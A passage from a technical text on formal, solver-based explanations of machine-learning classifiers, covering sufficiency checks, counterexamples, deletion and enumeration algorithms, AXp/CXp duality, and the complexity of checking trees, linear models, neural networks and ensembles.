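A solver that can optimise can find the margin by which an explanation is sufficient, as well as whether it is sufficient. For a model with two classes and one score, it can look for the matching input whose score is furthest towards the other class. If that input keeps the instance's class, the explanation is sufficient, and the margin is the gap between the input's score and the threshold where the class changes. In the distance example, the margin is 0.1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a similar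 approach for boosted trees that uses MaxSAT, an optimising version of SAT.

Chagas and colleagues found that these margins are often small. For one instance from the Adult income data, the model assigned a probability of 98% to the predicted class. A five-feature AXp for that instance guaranteed the class, but the model gave it a probability of only about 51% for some inputs matching the AXp.

### Why random testing cannot prove an explanation

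Anyone who can query the model can confirm a counterexample by running the model on it once, without trusting the solver or understanding the encoding. Confirming that no counterexample exists, however, requires an argument that covers every matching input.

Random testing works well when counterexamples are common. For the Anchors rule about the pit viper, 29 of the 32 combinations of the free tested features are counterexamples, so a random combination would refute the rule about nine times in ten. Like the sampling in Anchors, it can miss rare ones. Suppose an explanation leaves 30 binary features free and exactly one combination of their values changes the class. There are 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. The probability that a million uniform random draws include the right one is

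> 1 − (1 − 1/2³⁰)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.0009, or about 0.09%.

The test would therefore miss the counterexample more than 99.9% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it would take about 3.2 billion random draws, three times the number of combinations, because some draws repeat earlier ones.

If a million draws produce no counterexample, we can conclude with 95% confidence that counterexamples make up less than about three in a million of the combinations. With 1.07 billion combinations, there could still be up to about 3,200 counterexamples.

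Trying every combination would give a proof. At a million runs per second, 30 binary features would take about 18 minutes, but 60 would take more than 36,000 years. A solver can avoid most of this work because one deduction can rule out a huge number of inputs at once. In the pit viper proof, one comparison of −0.0445 with −0.0537 covered every animal with the six values.

One of the safety rules in Kumar's study is that the model should not predict sliding at sites that are more than 2.5 km from an open slope and have shaking below 0.35 g. The rule covers ranges instead of fixed values, but the solver checks it in the same way. Only four of the training sites met the conditions, and the ground had not slid at any of them. But within a second, the solver found a site 2.501 km from the slope, with shaking of 0.33 g, for which the model gave a 54% probability of sliding.

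### Refuted, proved or timed out

A check can end in three ways:

| Outcome | Solver's answer | What it means for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | "satisfiable", with an input | It is false, once the real model confirms the input |
| Proved | "unsatisfiable" | It is sufficient for the encoded model |
| Timed out | no answer, or "unknown" | It may be true or false |

The solver's terms are easy to misread, because "satisfiable" means that the explanation has failed. Specialised verifiers for neural networks produce the same three outcomes.

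A timeout is not even weak evidence that an explanation is true. For the arithmetic that tree models need, a solver will always reach an answer given enough time, but that may be longer than anyone is willing to wait. Most of Kumar's checks on the 100-tree model took less than five seconds. One check on another type of model took 1,331 seconds, or about 22 minutes, and then produced a counterexample. With a ten-minute limit, that check would have timed out, and anyone who counted the timeout as a pass would have accepted a false explanation.

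Whether a query finishes can also depend on how it is written. Kumar proved in two ways that stronger shaking never lowers one model's score. A single query about the whole model took 480 seconds, while separate queries about each of its 100 trees took 0.6 seconds in total. The separate queries are enough because the model's score is the sum of its trees' outputs, which can't fall if none of the outputs falls.

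Checking an explanation of a medium-sized model is often quick. For Ignatiev and colleagues' models with 50 trees per class, validating one explanation took an average of 0.05 to 1.33 seconds, depending on the dataset.

### When the encoding and the deployed model differ

The solver works on an encoding of the model, while users receive predictions from a program. If the encoding and the program disagree about some input, the solver can return a false counterexample or a false proof. Step 6 catches a false counterexample because the real model gives it the same class as the instance. A false proof is more dangerous because it comes with no input to test.

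XGBoost adds a constant, the *base score*, to the sum of the trees' outputs but stores it separately from the trees. Kumar warns that an encoding built from the trees alone will get every score wrong by that constant. An encoding can also combine the trees in the wrong way. If three trees assign a class the probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the class wins a majority vote by two to one, but its average probability is 0.43, so an encoding that counts votes would be wrong for a forest that averages probabilities.

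Rounding causes smaller differences. Most solvers for these problems use exact arithmetic, but models usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes to 0 in 64-bit arithmetic because the first addition rounds away the 1. Subtracting first would give 1.

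Two programs that run the same trees can produce different scores. *TreeWalker* (2026) presents a program that adds up the outputs of XGBoost models in 64-bit arithmetic, whereas XGBoost uses 32-bit. In an audit of 117,096 rows, its score was closer than XGBoost's to a precisely rounded reference on every row. A tiny difference in score rarely changes the class, but a solver searches all matching inputs, including those so close to the boundary that the difference can change it.

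Rounding can also change the path through a tree. A solver may return a value so close to a threshold that a 32-bit number can't represent it, and rounding may move it across the threshold. Kumar converts all thresholds and inputs to 32-bit values to avoid this, and runs every counterexample through the actual model. VoTE, a verifier for tree ensembles in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), uses the same number format as the software it checks, and adds and divides in the same order.

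Ties also need a rule. Kumar's model predicts the positive class only if the score is above 0, while Chagas and colleagues also count a score of exactly 0 as positive. The encoding of Ignatiev and colleagues treats any tie with the predicted class as a counterexample. If the deployed program resolves that tie in favour of the predicted class, running the input shows that it isn't a counterexample. An encoding that wrongly awards ties to the predicted class can miss a real counterexample and so produce a false proof. Ties matter in practice for forests with an even number of voting trees, and PyXAI had a bug in its tie rule.

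If an optimising solver finds that the worst matching score is further from the boundary than rounding errors in the sum could move it, those errors can't overturn the proof. The proof still depends on the program following the same paths through the trees as the encoding.

Another safeguard is to compare the encoding with the model on ordinary inputs. Kumar did this for one type of model with 20 test inputs, and the scores agreed to within 10⁻¹². Such a test would reveal a missing base score, but probably not a mistake that affects only ties. The explanation software can also have bugs, and Marques-Silva argued in 2026 that formal guarantees matter only if someone can check the software that produces them.

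## Using counterexamples to repair and shorten an explanation

When a solver refutes an explanation, the counterexample it returns helps identify the missing features. Let D be the set of features on which the counterexample differs from the instance. The two inputs agree on every other feature but have different classes, so D is a weak CXp. The counterexample also refutes any other set that contains no feature from D, so every correct explanation of the prediction must include at least one feature from D.

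### Adding what is missing

In the classifier with sixteen inputs, the input 1001 refuted the explanation {1} for the instance 1111. The two inputs differ in features 2 and 3, so the repair has to add feature 2 or feature 3 to the explanation.

- Adding feature 2 gives {1,2}, which is sufficient.
- Adding feature 3 gives {1,3}, which 1010 refutes. This input differs from 1111 in features 2 and 4. Adding feature 2 gives {1,2,3}, which is sufficient, although feature 3 is redundant. Adding feature 4 gives {1,3,4}, which 1011 refutes, and then only feature 2 is left to add.

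This procedure always ends, because each counterexample adds a feature and the set of all features is sufficient. A bad choice of feature only makes the explanation longer than it needs to be.

We can often avoid a bad choice by resetting some of the counterexample's features to the instance's values. Resetting feature 3 turns 1001 into 1011, which still has class 0. So {2} is a weak CXp, and every correct explanation must include feature 2. This check takes one run of the model.

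In their 2019 work on heuristic explanations, Ignatiev and colleagues repair explanations from the opposite direction. They start from the whole instance, which is always sufficient, and remove a feature whenever the solver can prove that the remaining ones are sufficient. They first try to remove the features that the faulty explanation left out, and then the ones it included, to keep as many of these as possible. To repair {1}, we would try to remove features 2, 3 and 4 before feature 1. Only features 3 and 4 can be removed, so the result is again {1,2}.

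For the pit viper, the repaired rule kept "no milk" and "no fins", two of the four conditions from Anchors. The method doesn't guarantee the fewest possible changes, as finding those would be a much harder problem.

Correct explanations can be much longer than the ones they replace. On German credit data with 21 features, Anchors' explanations averaged 2.2 features. After Ignatiev and colleagues repaired the false ones and shortened the redundant ones, the average was 9.0, and even the smallest correct explanations averaged 6.3. On data from the Lending Club website, the average rose only from 1.3 to 1.4.

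### Dropping what is redundant

The *deletion algorithm* turns any sufficient set into an AXp. It goes through the features one at a time, using the solver to check whether the set would still be sufficient without the feature. It drops the feature if the solver proves that the set would be, and keeps it if the solver finds a counterexample. The method for samples described earlier works the same way, but uses a table of counts instead of a solver.

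The following are two runs for the instance 1111, both starting from {1,2,3,4}.

| Step | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Result | Order 4, 3, 2, 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | test {2,3,4} | sufficient, drop 1 | test {1,2,3} | sufficient, drop 4 |
| 2 | test {3,4} | 0011 refutes it, keep 2 | test {1,2} | sufficient, drop 3 |
| 3 | test {2,4} | sufficient, drop 3 | test {1} | 1001 refutes it, keep 2 |
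| 4 | test {2} | 0100 refutes it, keep 4 | test {2} | 0100 refutes it, keep 1 |
| End | {2,4} | | {1,2} | |

Both results here are true, so the order in which the algorithm tests features only determines which AXp the user gets, whereas on the seven-point sample it determined whether the explanation was true. A user who would rather not see a certain feature can have the algorithm test it first.

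The result also depends on the starting set. From {1,2,3}, the algorithm can only return {1,2}, because that set doesn't contain feature 4. So when the algorithm starts from an explanation that has already passed the check, it shortens that explanation instead of replacing it with an unrelated one.

The algorithm is older than explainable AI. *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) credits Selman and Levesque with a version from 1990, and Marques-Silva traces the idea to Leslie Valiant. Variants such as QuickXplain try to drop several features at once.

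### Why testing single features is enough

A set of nine features has 511 proper subsets, but we can show that none of them is sufficient by testing only nine. This works because sufficiency is *monotone*, meaning that, as noted earlier, adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Removing features from an insufficient set therefore never makes it sufficient. Every proper subset is contained in one of the nine sets that lack a single feature, so if none of those nine is sufficient, none of the other 502 is either.

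Monotonicity is also why the deletion algorithm never has to test a feature twice. In the first run above, feature 2 was needed because 0011 matches 1111 on {3,4} but has class 0. The algorithm later dropped feature 3, but 0011 still matches 1111 on {4}, so feature 2 is still needed. Explanations that only have to hold with a given probability are not monotone, because adding a feature can lower the probability.

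To certify that a set X is an AXp, we need two things:

- a proof that X has no counterexample;
- for each feature in X, a counterexample to the set that remains when we drop that feature.

For {1,2}, the proof was the table of sixteen inputs, and the counterexamples were 0100 for feature 1 and 1001 for feature 2. The deletion algorithm collects both as it runs, getting the proof from the last successful drop and a counterexample for each feature it keeps.

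If the solver times out on a feature, the algorithm can keep that feature and continue. The result is still a weak AXp, but the feature may not be needed.

### The duality between AXps and CXps

A *hitting set* of a collection of sets contains at least one element from each of them. It is minimal if removing any element would stop it from being a hitting set. *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that the AXps of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa. The paper derived this from a theorem about fault diagnosis that Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s, but a direct proof is short.

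1. *A sufficient set hits every CXp.* Suppose X contains nothing from some CXp Y. By definition, some input of another class matches the instance on every feature outside Y. All of X lies outside Y, so this input is a counterexample to X, and X is not sufficient.
2. *A set that hits every CXp is sufficient.* Suppose X is not sufficient. Then it has a counterexample, and the features on which the counterexample differs from the instance form a weak CXp that contains nothing from X. Inside this weak CXp there is a CXp, and X misses that too.
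3. *The AXps are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the CXps.* By steps 1 and 2, the sufficient sets and the sets that hit every CXp are the same sets, so the minimal ones are also the same.
4. *The other direction.* A set Y is a weak CXp exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient, which means that they contain no complete AXp. This is the case exactly when Y has a feature from every AXp. The minimal sets of this kind are the CXps.

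For 1111, the CXps are {2} and {1,4}. A set that hits both must contain feature 2 and either feature 1 or feature 4, so the minimal hitting sets are {1,2} and {2,4}, which are the two AXps. Likewise, the minimal hitting sets of the AXps are the CXps. Feature 2 hits both AXps by itself, and a hitting set without feature 2 needs feature 1 to hit {1,2} and feature 4 to hit {2,4}, which gives {1,4}.

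The pit viper from the zoo model is a larger example. Changing any one of feathers, milk, backbone, fins or six legs changes its class, so each is a CXp. Tail and venom change the class only when both are changed, so together they form a sixth CXp. The pit viper's two AXps are the minimal hitting sets of these CXps, and each contains the five single features plus either tail or venom.

Several useful facts follow from the duality:

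- A feature is a CXp by itself exactly when it belongs to every AXp, as feature 2 does for 1111.
- A feature belongs to some AXp exactly when it belongs to some CXp. Someone checking a model for bias can therefore look for a sensitive feature in either kind of explanation.
- An instance has only one AXp exactly when each of its CXps is a single feature. Darwiche and Hirth's strict sense of "because" applies only in this case.

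*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that the duality holds for another notion of explanation exactly when that notion is monotone. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) shows that it also holds for instances with some values unspecified, and *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) shows that it holds for explanations that cover only inputs within a certain distance of the instance.

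### The same problem in constraint solving

Solver developers were already working on an equivalent problem. Suppose we encode the sixteen-input classifier, require class 0, and add the four constraints x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1. No input satisfies all of these conditions, since 1111 has class 1. We keep the encoding and the class 0 requirement, but can remove any of the four constraints.

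A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* (MUS) is a set of removable constraints that contradicts the fixed part, while no proper subset of it does. For example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 together form an MUS. A *minimal correction subset* (MCS) is a set of removable constraints whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, while removing any proper subset of it does not. The constraint x₂ = 1 is an MCS by itself, because 1011 satisfies all the others.

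The MUSes correspond to the AXps and the MCSes to the CXps, so programs that find or list MUSes and MCSes can find or list explanations with few changes.

### Listing every explanation

If a user rejects an explanation, the tool should be able to offer another. One approach is to find all the CXps first and then compute their minimal hitting sets. However, an instance can have exponentially many CXps, in which case the user might never see an AXp. Ignatiev and colleagues instead search for both at once, in a loop:

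1. Find a minimal hitting set of the CXps found so far that doesn't contain any AXp found so far. If there is none, stop.
2. Ask the solver whether this candidate is sufficient.
3. If it is, report it as an AXp. It has no redundant feature, because removing any feature would miss one of the known CXps.
4. If it isn't, shrink the counterexample's differences from the instance to a CXp, and report that.

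For 1111, the loop can run as follows.

| Candidate | Solver's answer | New explanation |
|---|---|---|
| the empty set | 1001 refutes it | CXp {2} |
| {2} | 0100 refutes it | CXp {1,4} |
| {1,2} | sufficient | AXp {1,2} |
| {2,4} | sufficient | AXp {2,4} |
| none left | | |

When no candidates remain, the list is complete. Any missing AXp would hit all the known CXps without containing a known AXp, so it would contain another candidate. A missing CXp would also mean that a candidate remained, because the features outside it hit every other CXp and contain no AXp.

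Ignatiev and colleagues used this loop to list every explanation of every prediction for six datasets. The models were boosted trees with 50 trees per class. The sizes below are averages per explanation, and the other figures are averages per prediction.

| Dataset | AXps | Features per AXp | CXps | Features per CXp | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 9.4 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
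| Lending (loans) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| German (credit) | 59.2 | 7.5 | 66.8 | 3.6 | 16.9 |
| Spambase (email) | 8.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

Some cases were much slower than average, such as one German credit prediction that took 193 seconds. On all six datasets, the CXps were shorter than the AXps but more numerous. A German credit applicant who receives one AXp sees, on average, one of about 59 equally valid explanations.

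These datasets have few features, and Ignatiev and colleagues cut Spambase to ten words per email to keep the task manageable. With more features, the full list may be too long to compute. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) applies the same loop to simple machines that accept or reject strings. It points out that the number of AXps can be exponential in the number of CXps, as in the earlier example with separate pairs of features.

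An incomplete list of CXps can still be informative. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model to distinguish real handwritten digits from fakes generated by a neural network. Each image had 784 pixels, so they listed only the first 2,000 CXps for an image, smallest first. For a real "6", many single pixels were CXps, including some at the edge of the image, where nobody writes. The fakes often had a few grey pixels there, which real digits rarely have, and the model had learned to rely on this difference. A pixel that is a CXp by itself belongs to every AXp for that image, so they had found part of every AXp without computing one.

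Explanations in terms of pixels are hard to read, so *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) runs the loop on concepts instead, testing whether erasing a set of them changes the model's prediction.

### Finding a smallest explanation

The deletion algorithm may not return a smallest AXp. For the university applicant described earlier, the smallest AXp consists of work experience and grades. If the algorithm tests grades first, it drops them and returns work experience, first application and exam. Further deletions cannot produce the shorter explanation, because it includes grades.

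We can find a smallest AXp by running the enumeration loop with a *smallest* hitting set as the candidate each time and stopping at the first sufficient candidate. Every AXp hits all the CXps found so far, so no AXp has fewer features than the candidate. In the table for 1111, the candidates have zero, one and two features, and the loop stops at {1,2}.

This search can use the full set of features on which a counterexample differs from the instance, without shrinking it to a CXp, because every correct explanation must include at least one of those features. If the search runs out of time, the size of its last candidate is still a lower bound on the length of any correct explanation. A user with a nine-feature AXp and a lower bound of eight knows that no correct explanation is more than one feature shorter.

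### Counterexamples that don't depend on an instance

The word "counterexample" has another meaning in this literature. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) uses it for a minimal set of feature values that forces the classifier to choose some class other than a given one. Such a set doesn't depend on any instance, and it usually leaves some features free, so it covers many inputs. Its counterpart is an "absolute explanation", a minimal set of values that forces the given class.

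For class 1 of the sixteen-input classifier, these are:

| Absolute explanations of class 1 | Counterexamples to class 1 in the 2019 sense |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 |
| x₂ = 1, x₄ = 1 | x₁ = 0, x₄ = 0 |
| x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0, x₄ = 0 | x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 |
| | x₂ = 0, x₄ = 1 |

A duality holds here as well, but it concerns values instead of features. Every absolute explanation and every counterexample assign different values to at least one shared feature. If some pair did not, an input could match both, and the classifier would have to give it two classes.

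The 2019 paper aimed to connect explanations with *adversarial examples*, inputs that differ slightly from a given input but get a different class. Giving the features a counterexample leaves free the instance's values produces an input of another class. The counterexample closest to the instance produces the closest such input.

A CXp is a weaker claim. For 1111, {2} is a CXp because changing x₂ to 0 changes the class to 0 when the other features keep their values. But x₂ = 0 doesn't force class 0 by itself, since the input 1000 also has x₂ = 0 and its class is 1, so x₂ = 0 is not in the right-hand column.

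In their 2026 paper on counterfactual explanations, Ignatiev and colleagues add the missing conditions. They take the input that the CXp leads to, here 1011, and compute an AXp for that input's class that includes the changed features. One such AXp is {2,3}, so setting x₂ to 0 gives class 0 as long as x₃ stays at 1, whatever the values of x₁ and x₄. The table lists x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1 as one of the counterexamples.

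Ignatiev and colleagues tried this on 3,755 predictions by boosted trees trained on 21 datasets. The CXps contained 2.0 features on average, and for at least half of the predictions the CXp contained only one. On average, a further 8.2 features had to keep their values to guarantee the new class.

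## How hard the check is for different models

The time a solver needs depends on the type of model and on the task. There are three tasks:

- checking whether a given set of features is sufficient;
- finding one subset-minimal sufficient set, which is an AXp;
- finding a smallest AXp.

Complexity theorists compare such tasks by how quickly the work grows as the input gets larger. Here the input is mainly the description of the model.

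### Four classes of problem

The theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions and sorts them into classes.

- **P** contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³.
- **NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does the bank's classifier ever accept an unemployed applicant?" is in NP because one such applicant is a certificate.
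- **coNP** contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this set of features sufficient?" is in coNP because a counterexample certifies the "no". A "yes" may have no short certificate.
- **Σ₂ᵖ** ("sigma two p") contains questions of the form "is there a choice that no reply can defeat?" An example is "is there a sufficient set of at most k features?", where the choice is a set and the reply is a counterexample. Even someone who has been handed the right set may still face a coNP question to confirm it.

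A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete, coNP-complete or Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists. They also believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than the other two kinds.

Barceló and colleagues classified these questions for three types of model with yes-or-no features. A *perceptron* adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A *multilayer perceptron* is a neural network made of several layers of such sums.

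| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the class? | P | P | NP-complete |

The second row is about smallest AXps. Finding a smallest AXp also settles the question for every k, so it is at least as hard as answering that question. The third row is about smallest CXps, which are easier to find for trees and networks because a single input is enough to prove a "yes" answer.

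### Linear models

Perceptrons are easy to check because each free feature affects the score separately. The lowest possible score comes from giving each free feature its worst value. For example, suppose a classifier has the score

> 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ − 2x₄ − 3.5

and predicts class 1 if the score is positive. The instance is 1110, which scores 5.5.

To check {1,2}, we set x₃ to 0 because its weight is positive, and x₄ to 1 because its weight is negative. The score is then 4 + 3 − 2 − 3.5 = 1.5. No other input that matches on {1,2} scores lower, so the set is sufficient. To check {1}, we also set x₂ to 0. The score falls to −1.5, so the input 1001 is a counterexample.

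The same reasoning gives a smallest AXp. With no features fixed, the lowest score is −5.5, at 0001. Fixing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the instance's values raises the lowest score by 4, 3, 2 and 2 respectively. A set is sufficient if fixing its features raises the lowest score by more than 5.5. No single feature does this, but features 1 and 2, which have the largest effects, together raise it by 7, so {1,2} is a smallest AXp. Barceló and colleagues prove that taking the features in order of importance gives a smallest sufficient set for every perceptron.

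The deletion algorithm can miss the smallest AXp here too. If it tests feature 1 first, it returns {2,3,4}, whose contributions also add up to 7.

### Decision trees

To check a set of features on a decision tree, we fix those features, cross out the branches that contradict them, and look at the leaves that an input can still reach. The set is sufficient if all of these leaves have the instance's class.

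The table below lists the paths of a decision tree for the sixteen-input classifier from the first section. The instance is again 1111, with class 1.

| Path | Class | Reachable when {2,4} is fixed | Reachable when {1} is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1, x₁ = 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| x₂ = 1, x₁ = 0, x₄ = 1 | 1 | yes | |
| x₂ = 1, x₁ = 0, x₄ = 0 | 0 | | |
| x₂ = 0, x₁ = 0 | 0 | | |
| x₂ = 0, x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1 | 0 | | yes |
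| x₂ = 0, x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0, x₄ = 0 | 1 | | yes |
| x₂ = 0, x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0, x₄ = 1 | 0 | | yes |

With {2,4} fixed, both reachable leaves have class 1, so the set is sufficient. With {1} fixed, two reachable leaves have class 0, and the last path gives the counterexample 1001. The work grows with the size of the tree, not the number of possible inputs, as long as each test uses one feature. Marques-Silva notes that if the tests can combine several features, even deciding whether a tree ever predicts a given class is NP-complete.

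Finding a smallest AXp of a decision tree is hard because there are so many sets to choose from. Barceló and colleagues prove this with a problem about graphs whose arrows never form a loop. A set of points *dominates* such a graph if every point outside the set has an arrow coming from a point in the set. Deciding whether some set of at most k points dominates the graph is NP-complete.

The graph becomes a decision tree with one yes-or-no feature per point. The tree tests each point before any point that has an arrow to it. When it reaches a point with value 0, it tests whether any point with an arrow to that one has value 1. If so, the class is 1, and otherwise it is 0. If every point has value 1, the class is 1.

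For the instance in which every feature is 1, the sufficient sets are exactly the sets that dominate the graph:

- If a set dominates the graph, the first 0 that the tree meets is at a point outside the set. That point has an arrow from a point in the set, whose value is fixed at 1, so the class is 1.
- If a set leaves some point undominated, we can give that point the value 0, every point tested before it the value 1, and all the remaining free points the value 0. The tree then finds no 1 among the points with arrows to it, so the class is 0.

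A fast method for finding smallest AXps of decision trees would therefore solve the graph problem too.

### Why neural networks are hard to check

A neural network can compute any logical formula. Many networks are built from *ReLU* units, which compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with 0. If x and y are each 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x" and max(0, x + y − 1) computes "x and y". All other formulas can be built from these two operations.

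Let φ be any formula. Deciding whether φ is *satisfiable*, meaning that some values of its variables make it true, is NP-complete. We build a network that takes the variables of φ and one extra input z. It outputs 0 if φ is true and z = 1, and outputs 1 otherwise, so every instance with z = 0 has class 1. We take one of these instances and check whether the empty set is sufficient for it.

- If φ is satisfiable, we take values that make it true and set z to 1. The network outputs 0, so this input is a counterexample.
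- If φ is unsatisfiable, the network never outputs 0, so the empty set is sufficient.

The network is not much larger than the formula, so the translation is fast. A fast check would therefore let us quickly decide whether any given formula is unsatisfiable, which is a coNP-complete problem. Barceló and colleagues use a similar proof based on formulas that are always true.

If φ is unsatisfiable, this network is constant, and the definition in the first section excludes constant classifiers. To avoid this, we can add another input w and make the network also output 0 whenever w = 1. For an instance with w = 0 and z = 0, the set {w} is then sufficient exactly when φ is unsatisfiable.

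Limiting a network to a few layers doesn't make the check easy, because the hardness results of Barceló and colleagues hold even for a small, fixed number of layers.

### One minimal set or a smallest one

The deletion algorithm tests each feature once, so it needs at most m oracle calls for an instance with m features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* gives the same linear bound for any model that a solver can handle. An instance with 60 features has about 10¹⁸ subsets of features, but the algorithm finds an AXp in at most 60 calls.

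For decision trees and perceptrons, each call takes polynomial time, so finding an AXp does too. For neural networks, a single call may take a very long time, but finding an AXp still takes at most m calls.

Confirming that a given set of features is an AXp requires checking that the set has no counterexamples, which is a coNP question, and that dropping any single feature would allow one, which is an NP question. Izza and Marques-Silva proved that for random forests this task is complete for Dᴾ, the class of problems that combine one question of each kind.

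Finding a smallest AXp can take many more calls. How many depends on whether the basic check is easy:

- If checking a set takes polynomial time, as for decision trees, "is there a sufficient set of at most k features?" is in NP. A SAT solver can answer it for each k, and a binary search over k needs only about six calls for 60 features. *ExplAIner* proves that a polynomial number of SAT calls is enough for a broad family of explanations whenever the basic checks take polynomial time. It treats this as an acceptable cost because the tree-based models in this field are often of moderate size.
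- If checking a set is itself coNP-complete, a single SAT call can't generally answer the question. The hitting-set search described earlier still works, but it may need exponentially many calls.

### Many trees, or two linear models

Random forests and boosted trees are made of decision trees, but the check is much harder for them than for a single tree. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) shows that it is coNP-complete for random forests.

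Marques-Silva's survey gives a short proof that voting can make even simple trees hard to analyse. It starts from a formula with n clauses, each true when at least one of its conditions holds. For each clause, we build a tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. We also add n − 1 trees that always vote 0. The forest has 2n − 1 trees, so class 1 needs n votes and wins only if every clause is true. Finding an input of class 1 is therefore the same as satisfying the formula. For an instance of class 0, the empty set of features is sufficient exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

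The check remains hard when the trees are small, because satisfiability is NP-complete even if every clause has only three variables, and a tree for such a clause needs only four leaves. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, prove that checking a set and finding a smallest one both remain hard when every tree has constant size.

Using fewer trees makes the check easier. With k trees of m leaves each, a checker can go through all mᵏ ways of choosing one leaf from each tree, discard those that no matching input can produce, and work out the class for the rest. Three trees with 24 leaves each have 13,824 combinations. Kumar's earthquake model, with 100 trees and 2,380 leaves in total, could have up to about 5 × 10¹³⁷.

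For a fixed number of trees, this method takes polynomial time. But Bassan, Amir and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption, no method can keep the exponent fixed as the number of trees grows. They conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones.

Combining just two linear models makes the check coNP-complete. The worst value of a feature for one model may be the best for the other, so we can't choose the worst value of each feature separately, as we can with a single linear model.

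The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a target T. One perceptron can test whether the sum of the chosen numbers is at least T, and another whether it is at most T. Both tests pass only if the sum is exactly T. Subset sum is only hard when the numbers can have many digits, so the result has little bearing on two models with small whole-number weights.

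Deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for tree ensembles and for ensembles of as few as five linear models. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* had stated this for random forests, but Bassan, Amir and colleagues found a gap in an earlier proof and gave a new one.

### Weaker guarantees are not always easier

It might seem that asking for less than a guarantee over the whole feature space would make explanations easier to compute. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, compare three weaker kinds of sufficiency for ReLU networks:

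| Kind of sufficiency | The prediction must stay the same when the free features take | Finding a smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | one fixed set of reference values | NP-complete |
| Robust | any values within a given distance of the instance | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Probabilistic | random values, with at least a given probability | NPᴾᴾ-hard |

Checking baseline sufficiency takes a single run of the network, but finding a smallest set is still hard because there are so many sets to choose from. NPᴾᴾ combines an NP-style search with questions about whether most outcomes have some property, and researchers believe it contains much harder problems than NP does.

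Finding a set close to the smallest size is also hard. For baseline and probabilistic sufficiency, guaranteeing a set at most n^(1−ε) times as large as the smallest is NP-hard, where n is the number of features and ε is any positive number. Returning all n features already gives a set at most n times as large as any non-empty smallest set, so a fast algorithm can't guarantee much better than that unless P = NP. For robust sufficiency, guaranteeing a factor of n^(1/2−ε) is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

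Allowing exceptions makes explanations for decision trees harder to find. Finding an AXp takes polynomial time, but *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that finding even a subset-minimal probabilistic explanation is hard. Probabilistic explanations are not monotone, so testing features one at a time no longer shows that an explanation is minimal. The paper also identifies easier cases, including decision trees in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never change the class from 1 to 0.

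Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, shows that fast algorithms can't reliably distinguish cases where a few features are enough from cases where nearly all are needed, unless satisfiability is much easier than researchers believe. In a tree with 10,000 features, for example, an algorithm might have to distinguish a case where ten features preserve the prediction for 75% of matching inputs from one where no set of fewer than 9,990 features preserves it for even 25%. The theorem covers gaps of this kind as the number of features grows.

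Monotonicity holds again if the explanation is about the model in general instead of one prediction. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) take the probability that a set of features preserves the prediction and average it over all instances. Adding a feature never lowers this average, and they can find a subset-minimal set for a decision tree in polynomial time. If the probabilities come from a finite dataset, they can do the same for any model, including a neural network. But a set with a high average may still have a low probability of preserving the prediction for the applicant who asked for an explanation.

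### How long solvers take on tree ensembles

These hardness results concern the worst case. Under standard complexity assumptions, no algorithm is fast on every model, but this doesn't determine how long a solver takes on models trained on ordinary data. The forest in Marques-Silva's proof, unlike a trained forest, is built to encode a difficult formula.

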